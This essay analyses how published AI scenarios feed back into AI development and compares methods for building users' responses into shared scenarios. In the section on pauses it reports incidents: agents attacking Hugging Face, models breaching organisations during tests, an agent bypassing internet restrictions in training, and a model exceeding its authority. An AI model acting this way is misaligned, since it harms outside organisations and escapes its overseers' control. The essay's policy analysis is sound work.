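In the first case, people slow AI down when a scenario worries them. If a producer publishes 10, the outcome is 5 and the producer looks alarmist. But if it had published 0, AI would have reached 10, so the warning may have been useful even though it was wrong. The published level matches the outcome only at 6.67. A producer that keeps correcting its scenario will approach that level, because each miss is half as large as the one before.

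The second case is a race. Each developer reads that powerful systems are coming, assumes its rivals will build them, and spends more to keep up. If the scenario says AI will reach level 5, it reaches 7, and if the scenario says 15, it reaches 13. A producer that publishes 10 will be exactly right, but that doesn't mean AI had to reach 10, since publishing a lower level would have led to a lower outcome.

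In the third case, governments overreact. A high published level makes them shut down most AI development, and a low one makes them drop their safeguards. A producer could publish 8 and be right, but if it starts at 9 and corrects itself each time, every miss is one and a half times as large as the last. The published levels soon go off the scale. In practice the outcome would hit some limit, and the scenarios would then swing between very high and very low levels. Frequent revision, which otherwise helps AI scenarios keep up with the evidence, would speed up the swings.

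A study can treat the trajectory as exogenous when the slope is close to zero. Suppose the scenarios in a set run from level 5 to level 15. With a slope of 0.02, publishing the highest scenario instead of the lowest raises the outcome by 0.2 points, which most studies can ignore. With a slope of −0.5, it lowers the outcome by five points, half the width of the set.

Nobody has measured these slopes for AI, and a single slope is probably too simple. A scenario set includes several levels, and readers may react only to the one that frightens them most or promises the most profit. Different readers may also react in opposite directions. In Take-Off, the Government Office for Science describes a world in which even a small lead in AI could leave an adversary defenceless against cyberattacks. A diplomat could read that as a reason to seek a treaty, while a defence ministry could read it as a reason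 to gain that lead first. Strong reactions might cancel out and leave a slope near zero, but the slope could shift if one side paid more attention than the other.

### Can a forecast stay true after publication?

Economists argued about how forecasts affect outcomes long before anyone wrote AI scenarios. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who read a forecast can act in ways that make it false. But according to Perdomo, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them.

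Their proofs rest on a theorem about continuous functions, which can be illustrated on the scale from 0 to 20. If the producer publishes 0, the outcome can't be lower than the published level, and if it publishes 20, the outcome can't be higher. So if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the published level rises from 0 to 20, the two must be equal at some point on the scale.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the result that, in most cases, at least one version of a self-defeating public prediction would be correct. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. The original result also concerns predictions that people believe, and it shows only that a self-confirming forecast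 exists, not how to find it.

Jumps are a practical concern for AI because policies often have thresholds. Suppose that a government bans AI systems that can complete month-long tasks if its official scenario predicts them for 2030, and does nothing otherwise. The scenario will be wrong either way, because predicting the systems leads to a ban that prevents them, and not predicting them allows them to arrive.

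*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple version of this problem. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A forecaster who always predicts the previous outcome publishes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and is wrong every time.

Their paper started a branch of machine-learning research on predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which someone fits a model to data, and people's use of the model then changes the data. For example, a bank whose model predicts that a borrower will default might charge a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

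Many companies deal with such changes by refitting the model again and again, much as a scenario producer revises its set. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting settles down if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε limits how far the outcomes can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The slope of the penalty for errors changes by at least γ and at most β per unit. If the penalty is the square of the error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. For a straight-line response, ε is the absolute value of the slope. That is why the first two sequences in the table settle and the third does not. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that refitting can fail if the condition doesn't hold.

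### Accurate, stable and useful are different aims

A prediction is *stable* if it is the best one for the world it brings about, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it. It is *optimal* if no alternative would have a smaller error in the world that the alternative would bring about. The two are the same unless predictions influence outcomes, in which case they can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin.

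In a simplified version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%. For every ten points the forecast rises above 50%, the true chance of heads rises by three points.

| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable forecast gives the exact chance of heads. The optimal forecast exaggerates it by 7.5 points but has a slightly smaller average error, because it makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

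The gap between the stable prediction and the optimal one is small here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small when the response to the prediction is weak and the penalty for errors meets certain mathematical conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases showing that without such conditions, the gap can be arbitrarily large.

In a later paper, Perdomo shows that a forecaster can always find predictions that are right on average, even if the response has jumps, by choosing among several at random. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, the forecaster could publish a number just below one half half the time and just above it the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be about one half, but the forecasts wouldn't help readers tell which outcome will follow.

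The method also needs many repetitions. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error requires four times as many observations. AI will develop only once between now and 2030, and the British government has issued only two sets of scenarios.

None of these aims takes account of whether the outcome is good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to influence events, and gives medicine as an example. A doctor who predicts an illness early hopes to prevent it, which would make the prediction wrong. Scoring an AI scenario only by its accuracy could therefore count a successful warning as a mistake.

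But a producer that cares only about influence has a reason to exaggerate. With R = 10 − 0.5p, publishing 20 brings AI capability down to 0. This works only while people believe the scenario, and they would probably stop reacting after a few false alarms. A government also needs to know what it is preparing for, which it can't learn from an exaggerated scenario. Shared scenarios are especially unsuited to such persuasion, because the exaggeration would affect the results of every study that uses them.

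### Policies inside the official scenarios

The two official sets of 2026 already contain responses by governments, and users can easily overlook them.

The Government Office for Science excludes only British government policy from its scenarios, and other governments are very active in them. The United States steers its leading AI companies in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and in Take-Off it controls the most advanced systems through a partnership with them. Including other governments' policies is reasonable for most users, since a British health department can hardly change American policy.

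Augmented Growth is more awkward because it appears to assume a British policy after all. In it, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on international safety standards for the most capable AI systems, and the Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. A department that used the scenario to test a proposal to negotiate such standards would find them already in place.

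The scenario also attributes the standards to dangerous incidents, which drove progress on technical safety and prompted international cooperation. This matters for *backcasting*, an exercise the office recommends, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Officials who choose Augmented Growth would need to know whether governments could agree on the standards without the incidents, but the scenario describes only a route that includes them.

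Backcasting treats the future as something Britain can influence, whereas testing a policy against five given futures treats those futures as fixed. Both exercises are useful, but a department that mixes them could credit its policy twice, once for bringing about a good scenario and again for performing well in it.

This problem is wider in the OECD's scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues name policy as a possible cause of all four classes, not only Progress Slows, but they also allow that each could arise without it. Progress Stalls, for example, might result from technical limits while investment stays high and the public accepts AI.

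A stall in AI progress could result from technical limits or from government rules, with the same capability scores and task lengths in either case. The cause may not matter for a study of what AI can do to hospitals, but it matters a great deal for a study of AI policy. If technical limits caused the stall, a government could relax its rules without restarting progress. If the rules caused it, relaxing them might bring the dangers back within a few years.

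A mitigation study can also count a policy twice. Suppose that cyberattacks would cost hospitals $10 billion a year without a licensing rule for AI developers, and that the rule slows AI enough to reduce the cost by 40%, to $6 billion. If the rule causes the slowdown in the Progress Slows scenario, a team using that scenario starts with losses of $6 billion. If the team then applies the 40% reduction again, it reports losses of $3.6 billion, which is $2.4 billion too low.

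The producer could prevent this by giving each scenario one cause, or by keeping policy in a separate layer, as climate researchers do. Hobbs and colleagues had some reason to leave the causes open, because they consider it uncertain how much, and in which direction, social and political factors influence AI. But governments, the main audience for the OECD's paper, control several of these influences. The paper mentions a data centre project in Chile that stopped until its developers dealt with concerns about its water use. It also cites a prediction that data centres will account for 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030, which will force governments to decide who gets the power.

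### Pauses after incidents and tests

Events in August and September 2026 showed that leading developers sometimes hold back. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

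Anthropic's models breached three organisations during wrongly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Accounts of the reason differ. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects the pause with incidents over the summer.

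OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence that developers respond to incidents and test results, but they provide little evidence of how developers respond to published scenarios. The difference matters for the response function because an incident is part of the trajectory. A producer can write a scenario in which developers pause for some weeks whenever their agents attack an outside company, and that scenario can still come true after publication. A response to the scenario itself is harder to include because it changes whenever the scenario does.

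The decisions also affected different parts of the trajectory. Pausing training can slow the growth of capability. Shelving a finished model mainly limits access, since the developer still has the model and may be able to use it internally. In the British scheme, pausing would lower the capability score and shelving would lower the access score. Both scores matter to a cyber study, because a capable model does less damage if criminals can't obtain it.

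The closest case to a company responding to a publication involves an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The essay may well have prompted the promise, but it was a competitor's argument published after a summer of incidents, so it is hard to tell how much the text itself contributed. The promise was also about evaluators, not about slower training.

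At the end of September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is too recent to show any effect on AI progress.

Scenarios might still have influenced the pauses indirectly. A developer that had already thought through what a rogue agent could do might have written stricter rules about when to stop, and then followed them after an incident. Showing this would require tracing a rule back to a particular scenario, and no public account of the pauses seems to do so.

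### Moore's law as a shared target

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of AI help shape its development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Their main example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry made it the baseline for technology roadmaps, so that companies, investors and governments could plan around the same rate of improvement. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that rate. This is the race case described above, with a positive slope.

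Hobbs and colleagues use Moore's law, which they describe as a doubling of computing power about every two years over five decades, as the historical parallel for the Progress Continues scenario. If the industry kept to that rate partly because everyone had agreed to aim for it, Moore's law is evidence of what a shared target can achieve as well as how long a technical trend can last. Progress Continues could become such a target for AI developers, particularly if investors start to judge companies by whether they keep up with it.

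One historical case can't show how large the effect was. Smaller and faster chips were profitable, so companies would probably have improved them quickly without a roadmap. Sarma and colleagues don't estimate the difference the roadmap made, and they give no measured example from AI.

The direction of a forecast's effect on the trajectory is also uncertain. Optimistic forecasts bring in money, which should speed AI up, but they also make regulation seem more urgent, which could slow it down. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimistic or pessimistic narratives may reinforce themselves or provoke rules that change the trajectory in unintended ways. They also think shared timelines can be useful, for example in coordinating safety research. A timeline can help with coordination even if it is wrong, as long as enough people plan around it.

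### Does competition make the trajectory exogenous after all?

A sceptic could accept that developers pause after incidents and still treat AI progress as fixed, because if one developer slows down, another takes the lead. On this view, no single company has much influence on what the best AI systems can do.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose that the leading developer pauses for t months, and that its closest rival is g months behind and carries on at the usual rate. The delay at the frontier is then

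delay = the smaller of t and g

A six-month pause by a leader that is only two months ahead delays the frontier by two months. The next table applies this to Progress Continues, where the software horizon doubles every seven months.

| Pause | Delay at the frontier | Horizon in mid-2030, hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 585 |
| Every leading developer, two weeks | Two weeks | 559 |
| The leader alone, six months | Two months | 480 |
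| Every leading developer, six months | Six months | 323 |

By this measure, pauses of a few weeks hardly matter. Even if every leading developer had stopped completely for two weeks, the horizon in 2030 would be less than 5% shorter, well within measurement error. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only part of its training.

Competition also affects whether developers are willing to pause. Anthropic had pledged not to continue development without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If several companies have such a policy and none has a large lead, all of them might continue even if each would prefer a general pause.

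The argument is persuasive for a company acting alone, but weaker when developers act together, as the last row of the table shows, or when a government controls something they all need, such as electricity. The calculation also assumes that the leader's pause doesn't change what the rival does. The rival might take the pause as a sign of danger and stop too, or as an opportunity and speed up.

Competition can also make the trajectory more sensitive to what people publish. In the race case, developers respond strongly to a scenario because they fear falling behind. A company may therefore be able to speed up AI development considerably, for example by announcing that it expects to automate AI research within two years, even if it can do little to slow development by pausing.

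Whether a study can treat the trajectory as exogenous depends on who will use it and what they can decide. A hospital choosing a backup system can take the scenario as given, and so can a company considering a two-week pause by itself. A government negotiating a six-month pause by every leading developer can't, because its decision alone could cut the 2030 horizon by almost half.

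## How can scenarios include the responses of those who use them?

A government that negotiates a pause in AI development needs to know how everyone else will react once it begins. An invented example with two rounds of decisions shows how much these reactions can matter.

Suppose a reference scenario puts AI capability at 10 on a scale from 0 to 20. At that level, AI-enabled attacks cost one country's hospitals $100 million a year, and each additional unit of capability adds $20 million. One developer then holds back its next model, which lowers capability to 8. A rival sees a chance to win customers and restores half the lost capability.

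| | Capability | Loss per year, $ million | Benefit of restraint, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 100 | |
| After the developer's restraint | 8 | 60 | 40 |
| After the rival's reaction | 9 | 80 | 20 |

A study that stopped after the first round would report twice the real benefit. If r is the share of the lost capability that rivals restore, the benefit is

benefit = $40 million × (1 − r)

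If r is 1, the restraint achieves nothing, and if rivals overshoot, it does harm. Two rounds may also be too few. If rivals restored half of the remaining gap in each later round, the benefit would fall to $10 million, then $5 million, and eventually almost nothing. The methods for including responses differ mainly in who supplies r and who decides when the reactions stop.

### A layer of responses on top of a fixed reference

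Climate researchers keep policy separate from the rest of a scenario, and a producer of AI scenarios could do the same. It could publish a reference scenario in which nobody changes course, together with short sheets that each describe one possible response.

For AI, a reference with a cut-off date for policies would work better than one with no policies at all, because developers already test their models and governments already have relevant laws. The reference would include every law and company rule in force when the producer issues it, much as the newest Medium climate scenario includes the policies of 2025. All later decisions by developers and governments would go into the layer.

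Here are two such sheets, with invented entries.

| Field | Developer's sheet | Government's sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Holds back its next model for a year | Requires a licence for the largest training runs |
| Trigger | The model exceeds its authority in two internal tests | An AI-assisted attack closes hospitals for over a week |
| Time until it takes effect | 1 week | 18 months (9–30) |
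| Change in capability, before others react | 2 units lower (0–3) | 3 units lower (1–5) |
| Reaction of others | Rivals restore 50% of the loss (0–100) | Developers abroad restore 30% (0–80) |
| End | The model passes the same tests | A new law replaces the rule |
| Evidence | Expert judgement | Expert judgement |

The line for the reaction of others matters most, because without it a study would report the $40 million. Teams also can't simply add the sheets together, because one developer's decision to hold back a model may change nothing during a pause that already applies to everyone.

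Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried a similar arrangement with short stories about AI in the media. They used three stories for each of three harms, including political manipulation, and set them in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had suggested actions for particular actors, such as news publishers disclosing their use of AI.

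A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of these actions were in force. A model that the team had aligned with the public's ratings then scored both versions from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. The reduction in harm was

0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in the number score

For example, if severity fell from 4 to 3 and the number score fell from 4 to 3.5, the reduction would be about 0.8. The original story stays the same, so a reader can compare any two sets of actions.

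Barnett and colleagues stress that the scores measure perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. The method also relies on a language model to determine what a policy achieves, without requiring it to account for a rival's reaction. It may help narrow down a long list of policies, but it can't provide r.

The number of combinations is another difficulty. The public's 31 suggestions against political manipulation give 2³¹, or more than two billion, possible sets. The team searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the sets that score best. When the team weighted harm reduction, cost and public support equally, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular actions, but it selected many more when harm reduction had priority. Study teams will rarely choose the same set from so many, so a producer of shared scenarios would do better to publish a few standard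 packages of responses.

Adding a sheet is quick, because existing studies of the reference remain valid. Studies stay largely comparable if each one names the sheets it used. The main difficulty is finding evidence for the numbers, which at present would rest mostly on expert judgement.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The non-profit AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In an August 2026 update, it specified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none, so the forecasters' dates were not fully comparable.

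One of the milestones is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project's simplest model starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programming today. It assumes that this factor minus one doubles at regular intervals:

months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂((factor needed − 1) ÷ (factor today − 1))

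Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, puts today's factor at 2, the doubling time at five months and the factor needed at 20. This gives 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows show invented responses.

| Assumption | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| AI speeds up programming by a factor of 1.04 today | 44 |
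| AI speeds up programming by a factor of 4 today | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Every developer pauses completely for six months | 27 |
| Limits on computing power raise the doubling time to 10 months | 42 |

The factor of 1.04 comes from a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The factor of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who he thinks probably overestimate it.

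The technical uncertainty alone runs from 13 to 44 months, so the forecast is a weak guide to when the milestone will arrive, but a better guide to how much a response would delay it. In this model, a complete six-month pause delays the milestone by six months whatever today's factor is. But doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait, so its effect in months depends heavily on the starting estimate.

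The project's full model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A producer could use the forecast without a slowdown as a reference and run such policies through the same model.

The condition excludes decisions to slow AI down but not the investment that speeds it up, so a forecast that attracts money could still help to make itself come true. Forecasters can also find it hard to tell a technical limit from a decision to slow down. One of the project's forecasters suggests that unreliable behaviour by AI systems may become the main bottleneck for automated coding. If a company holds back a model because it takes actions it isn't authorised to take, forecasters could reasonably count that as either a technical limit or a decision to delay.

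The third weakness is that forecasts become hard to score once somebody slows AI down, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI paused some of its training in the same month as the update, and a forecaster whose milestone arrives late could always blame the pause. To prevent this, the producer would have to state in advance which actions count as a slowdown and how many months of delay each one excuses.

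This method is fast enough for a small team to revise its estimates several times a year. It also makes forecasts easier to compare if everyone adopts the same condition.

### Branches at a decision

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on how the leading American company responds when it finds signs in the autumn of 2027 that its newest AI system is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the system and builds safer ones, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

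Studies that use either ending share the same history up to the split, so their early results are comparable. The endings also show decision-makers which choice matters. But they don't measure how much slowing down would help, because the writers decided that it would lead to safer systems.

Some evidence suggests that *AI 2027* predicted technology better than it predicted how people would act. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in August 2026, it found AI progressing at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. It considered the section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, very accurate. It counted the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China's government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority. The largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, although the project now doubts that it chose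 a good survey question. The technical predictions had errors too, such as overestimating how much AI would speed up AI research. This is only one scenario, graded by its own writers, but the results are a reason to trust the shared history more than what follows the split.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* similarly compares a response with a reference scenario. In its story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. The story can help officials work out what such a plan would require, but not whether it would work.

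The number of endings grows quickly, since three decisions with two options each give eight. CFG limited the total to ten by writing five core scenarios that each split into two paths. Even so, two study teams that each picked an ending at random would have only a one in ten chance of picking the same one. A producer can avoid this by asking every team to run the same pair of endings first.

Writing a new branch takes longer than adding a response sheet, because the writer has to work out years of consequences. Outsiders can share this work. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to its *About Us* page, and one early adviser wrote another branch of *AI 2027*. But branches by different writers may rest on different assumptions, so differences between two branches may not result from the decision that separates them.

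### Asking the same firms twice

A producer can also ask users what they would do, tell them the combined effect of those actions, and ask again. The Bank of England (2024) did this with a scenario of a shock to financial markets.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis drives up interest rates and a hedge fund defaults, all within ten business days. The firms were given a day-by-day story and told how around 40 market variables moved.

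In the first round, investors worked out how the shock would affect them each day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported how they would trade and lend. Bank of England staff added up the answers, scaled them to represent the whole market and compared what firms expected of one another. Firms wanted to sell about £3 billion more in sterling corporate bonds than others were willing to buy at the scenario's prices.

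In the second round, the Bank told firms about the main problems and made the scenario worse to reflect them. Corporate bond prices fell further, and loans became harder to get. Some insurers and pension schemes responded by buying bonds, but about £2 billion in sell orders still found no buyer. Most sellers needed cash or wanted to reduce risk, so they kept selling at the lower prices.

In the hospital example, the second round halved the benefit of restraint. In the Bank's exercise, it reduced the gap by about a third, because lower prices attracted some buyers. The Bank also looked for a spiral in which falling bond prices would force many more sales and found no sign of one, which gave it some reason to stop after two rounds.

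Comparing the firms' answers was probably more useful than either total. More than half of the participating fund managers thought they could raise urgent cash through additional *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. The banks' answers implied that over a third of these managers would have got no extra repo from any participating bank for at least one of their funds. Other estimates were too pessimistic. When firms that trade through clearing houses estimated how much extra collateral they would have to provide, the median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own figure.

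AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. Each might plan to pause if its rivals did too, but expect a rival to pause first. Someone could see this problem only by comparing all the companies' plans.

The exercise was slow, taking 17 months for a scenario that lasts two weeks. The Bank launched it in June 2023 and began the first round that November, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. It published its findings in November 2024. Over 17 months, the software time horizon in the OECD's Progress Continues scenario grows more than fivefold.

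The financial system had also changed by then. The firms based their answers on their positions in October 2023, when hedge funds lent more than they borrowed in the government bond repo market. A year later, hedge funds were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could lead to up to £5 billion of additional government bond sales, more than doubling the sales in the exercise.

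Repeated rounds also make results harder to compare, because answers from the second round refer to a different scenario. Each study would have to specify which round it used. The answers are still only statements of intent, and the Bank warns that in a real crisis, banks might be more cautious about buying bonds than they said.

The Bank of England is now running a second exercise, on private lending and investment. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year global recession and involves 46 participants. After the first round, firms will learn in aggregate how the others acted and may then revise their answers. The Bank expects to publish its final report in 2027. The five-year period makes this a closer model for AI scenarios than a two-week shock.

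AI has far fewer leading developers than finance has firms, which makes it harder to keep their answers confidential. If only two took part, each could subtract its own answer from the published total and learn exactly what the other planned. A public body would probably have to collect the answers and publish only broad conclusions. Developers might also overstate their willingness to pause if they expected a regulator to reward caution, so the organiser should compare their answers with their past behaviour.

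### Letting the players make the trajectory

In a tabletop exercise, people play companies, governments and sometimes AI systems, and their moves determine how the story continues. The AI Futures Project has run one such game more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from leading AI developers, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

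The game starts in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI system that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. AI Futures Project says this is the last point in its scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme measures. The organisers therefore treat events up to that point as fixed and let the players decide what happens next.

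The results vary widely. Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some and is misaligned in others. Governments sometimes stay passive and leave power to the leading company. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

The organisers describe this variation but don't give the number of runs that ended each way. Even exact counts would be weak evidence about probabilities. If 3 of 30 runs ended in world war, for example, and we treated the runs as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 2% to 27%. That rate would also apply only to these players, rules and starting point, and people may take risks in an afternoon's game that they would avoid in office.

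The games and the scenario are also not independent evidence for each other. More than a dozen games informed *AI 2027*, and the games now start from the finished scenario. If the writers and players share a mistaken idea of how governments behave, the games could reinforce it.

Games are better at revealing responses that nobody had thought of. For example, a player who represents a rival company may react to a pause by hiring the pausing company's researchers, and a producer could then add that reaction to its response layer. Intelligence Rising, another strategy game about the future of AI, also lets players' decisions shape events and could serve the same purpose.

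A single game is quick, but its results are the hardest to compare because each run follows a different trajectory. Organisers could make comparison easier by using the same opening position and rules every time and publishing each run's moves and ending. A downstream study could then use one recorded run as its scenario, though there would be no reason to assume that run was typical.

### Which method suits which user?

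A small state can do little about the decisions of the United States, China or the leading developers, but it can treat those decisions as branches of the scenario and test its own plans in each branch. For example, its health ministry could check whether its hospitals would cope both with and without an international agreement to slow AI down.

A frontier developer that acts alone needs to know how its rivals will react, so the response layer suits it best. It could begin with a game to discover possible reactions and then calculate the result for a range of values of r. If holding back the model in the hospital example costs $30 million a year, doing so is worth the cost to society only if rivals restore less than a quarter of the lost capability. The developer can then look for evidence on whether rivals would restore that much.

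Developers that want to act together have the most to gain from repeated rounds, because their plans depend on one another. Comparing those plans can show whether each developer expects someone else to pause first. An outside organiser would have to protect the developers' commercial secrets, and competition law might limit what they could agree on.

An international body may be able to change the trajectory more than anyone else, so it needs a credible account of what happens if it does nothing. A forecast that assumes no slowdown can provide this, and the body can compare it with a branch that includes an agreement. Before governments sign, the body could also run two rounds with them to find out how each would respond if another country broke the agreement. This would take many months, but the negotiations also take that long.

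### When should a producer reissue a scenario?

A producer can retire a scenario once tests show that AI has overtaken it. If users respond to the scenario, for example by pausing AI development, it may need a new edition sooner, because the producer can know about the pause long before any test shows its effect. But if the producer reissued the scenario after every announcement, teams could never finish their work on a common version.

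The producer should first check whether the scenario set already covers the response. If the set has a branch for it, the producer only has to announce which branch the world has taken. If the response has its own sheet, teams can add that sheet to the existing reference. If the response is a promise without a date or any means of verification, the producer should only add a note.

When users respond in ways the set of scenarios doesn't cover, the size of the effect matters. The one-page specification proposed earlier gave a software time horizon of 190 hours for June 2028, with a range of 100 to 300. If every leading developer paused completely for six months, the central value would fall by almost half, to 105 hours. But that is still within the range, so a rule based on the range would not trigger a new edition.

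A better rule would compare the old and new central values. For example, the producer could reissue the scenario if a response changes an important value by more than a quarter. With a doubling time of seven months, a drop of a quarter corresponds to a delay of about three months at the frontier.

It also matters when the producer reissues the scenario. In the hospital example, if it did so right after the developer's restraint, it would publish a capability of 8. The rival's reaction would soon make that wrong, and studies based on it would estimate losses of $60 million when the real figure was $80 million. The producer could instead publish a notice at once with a range of 8 to 10, then issue the new edition after rivals have had time to react.

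The new reference would then put capability at 9, which already includes the developer's restraint and the rival's reaction. The producer would have to withdraw the developer's sheet for this edition, or teams would count the restraint twice. The producer should keep the old reference available, because finding out what the restraint achieved still requires comparing 9 with the old reference's 10.

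Producers can update different parts of a scenario on different schedules. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems become able to do, while workforce measures can wait for observed changes such as job losses. After a major response, a producer could similarly reissue the capability and access values for cyber teams within weeks, but leave the employment values alone until labour statistics show an effect. Each value would then need its own version number, so that a reader who combines a cyber study with a labour study can check whether both assume the same response.
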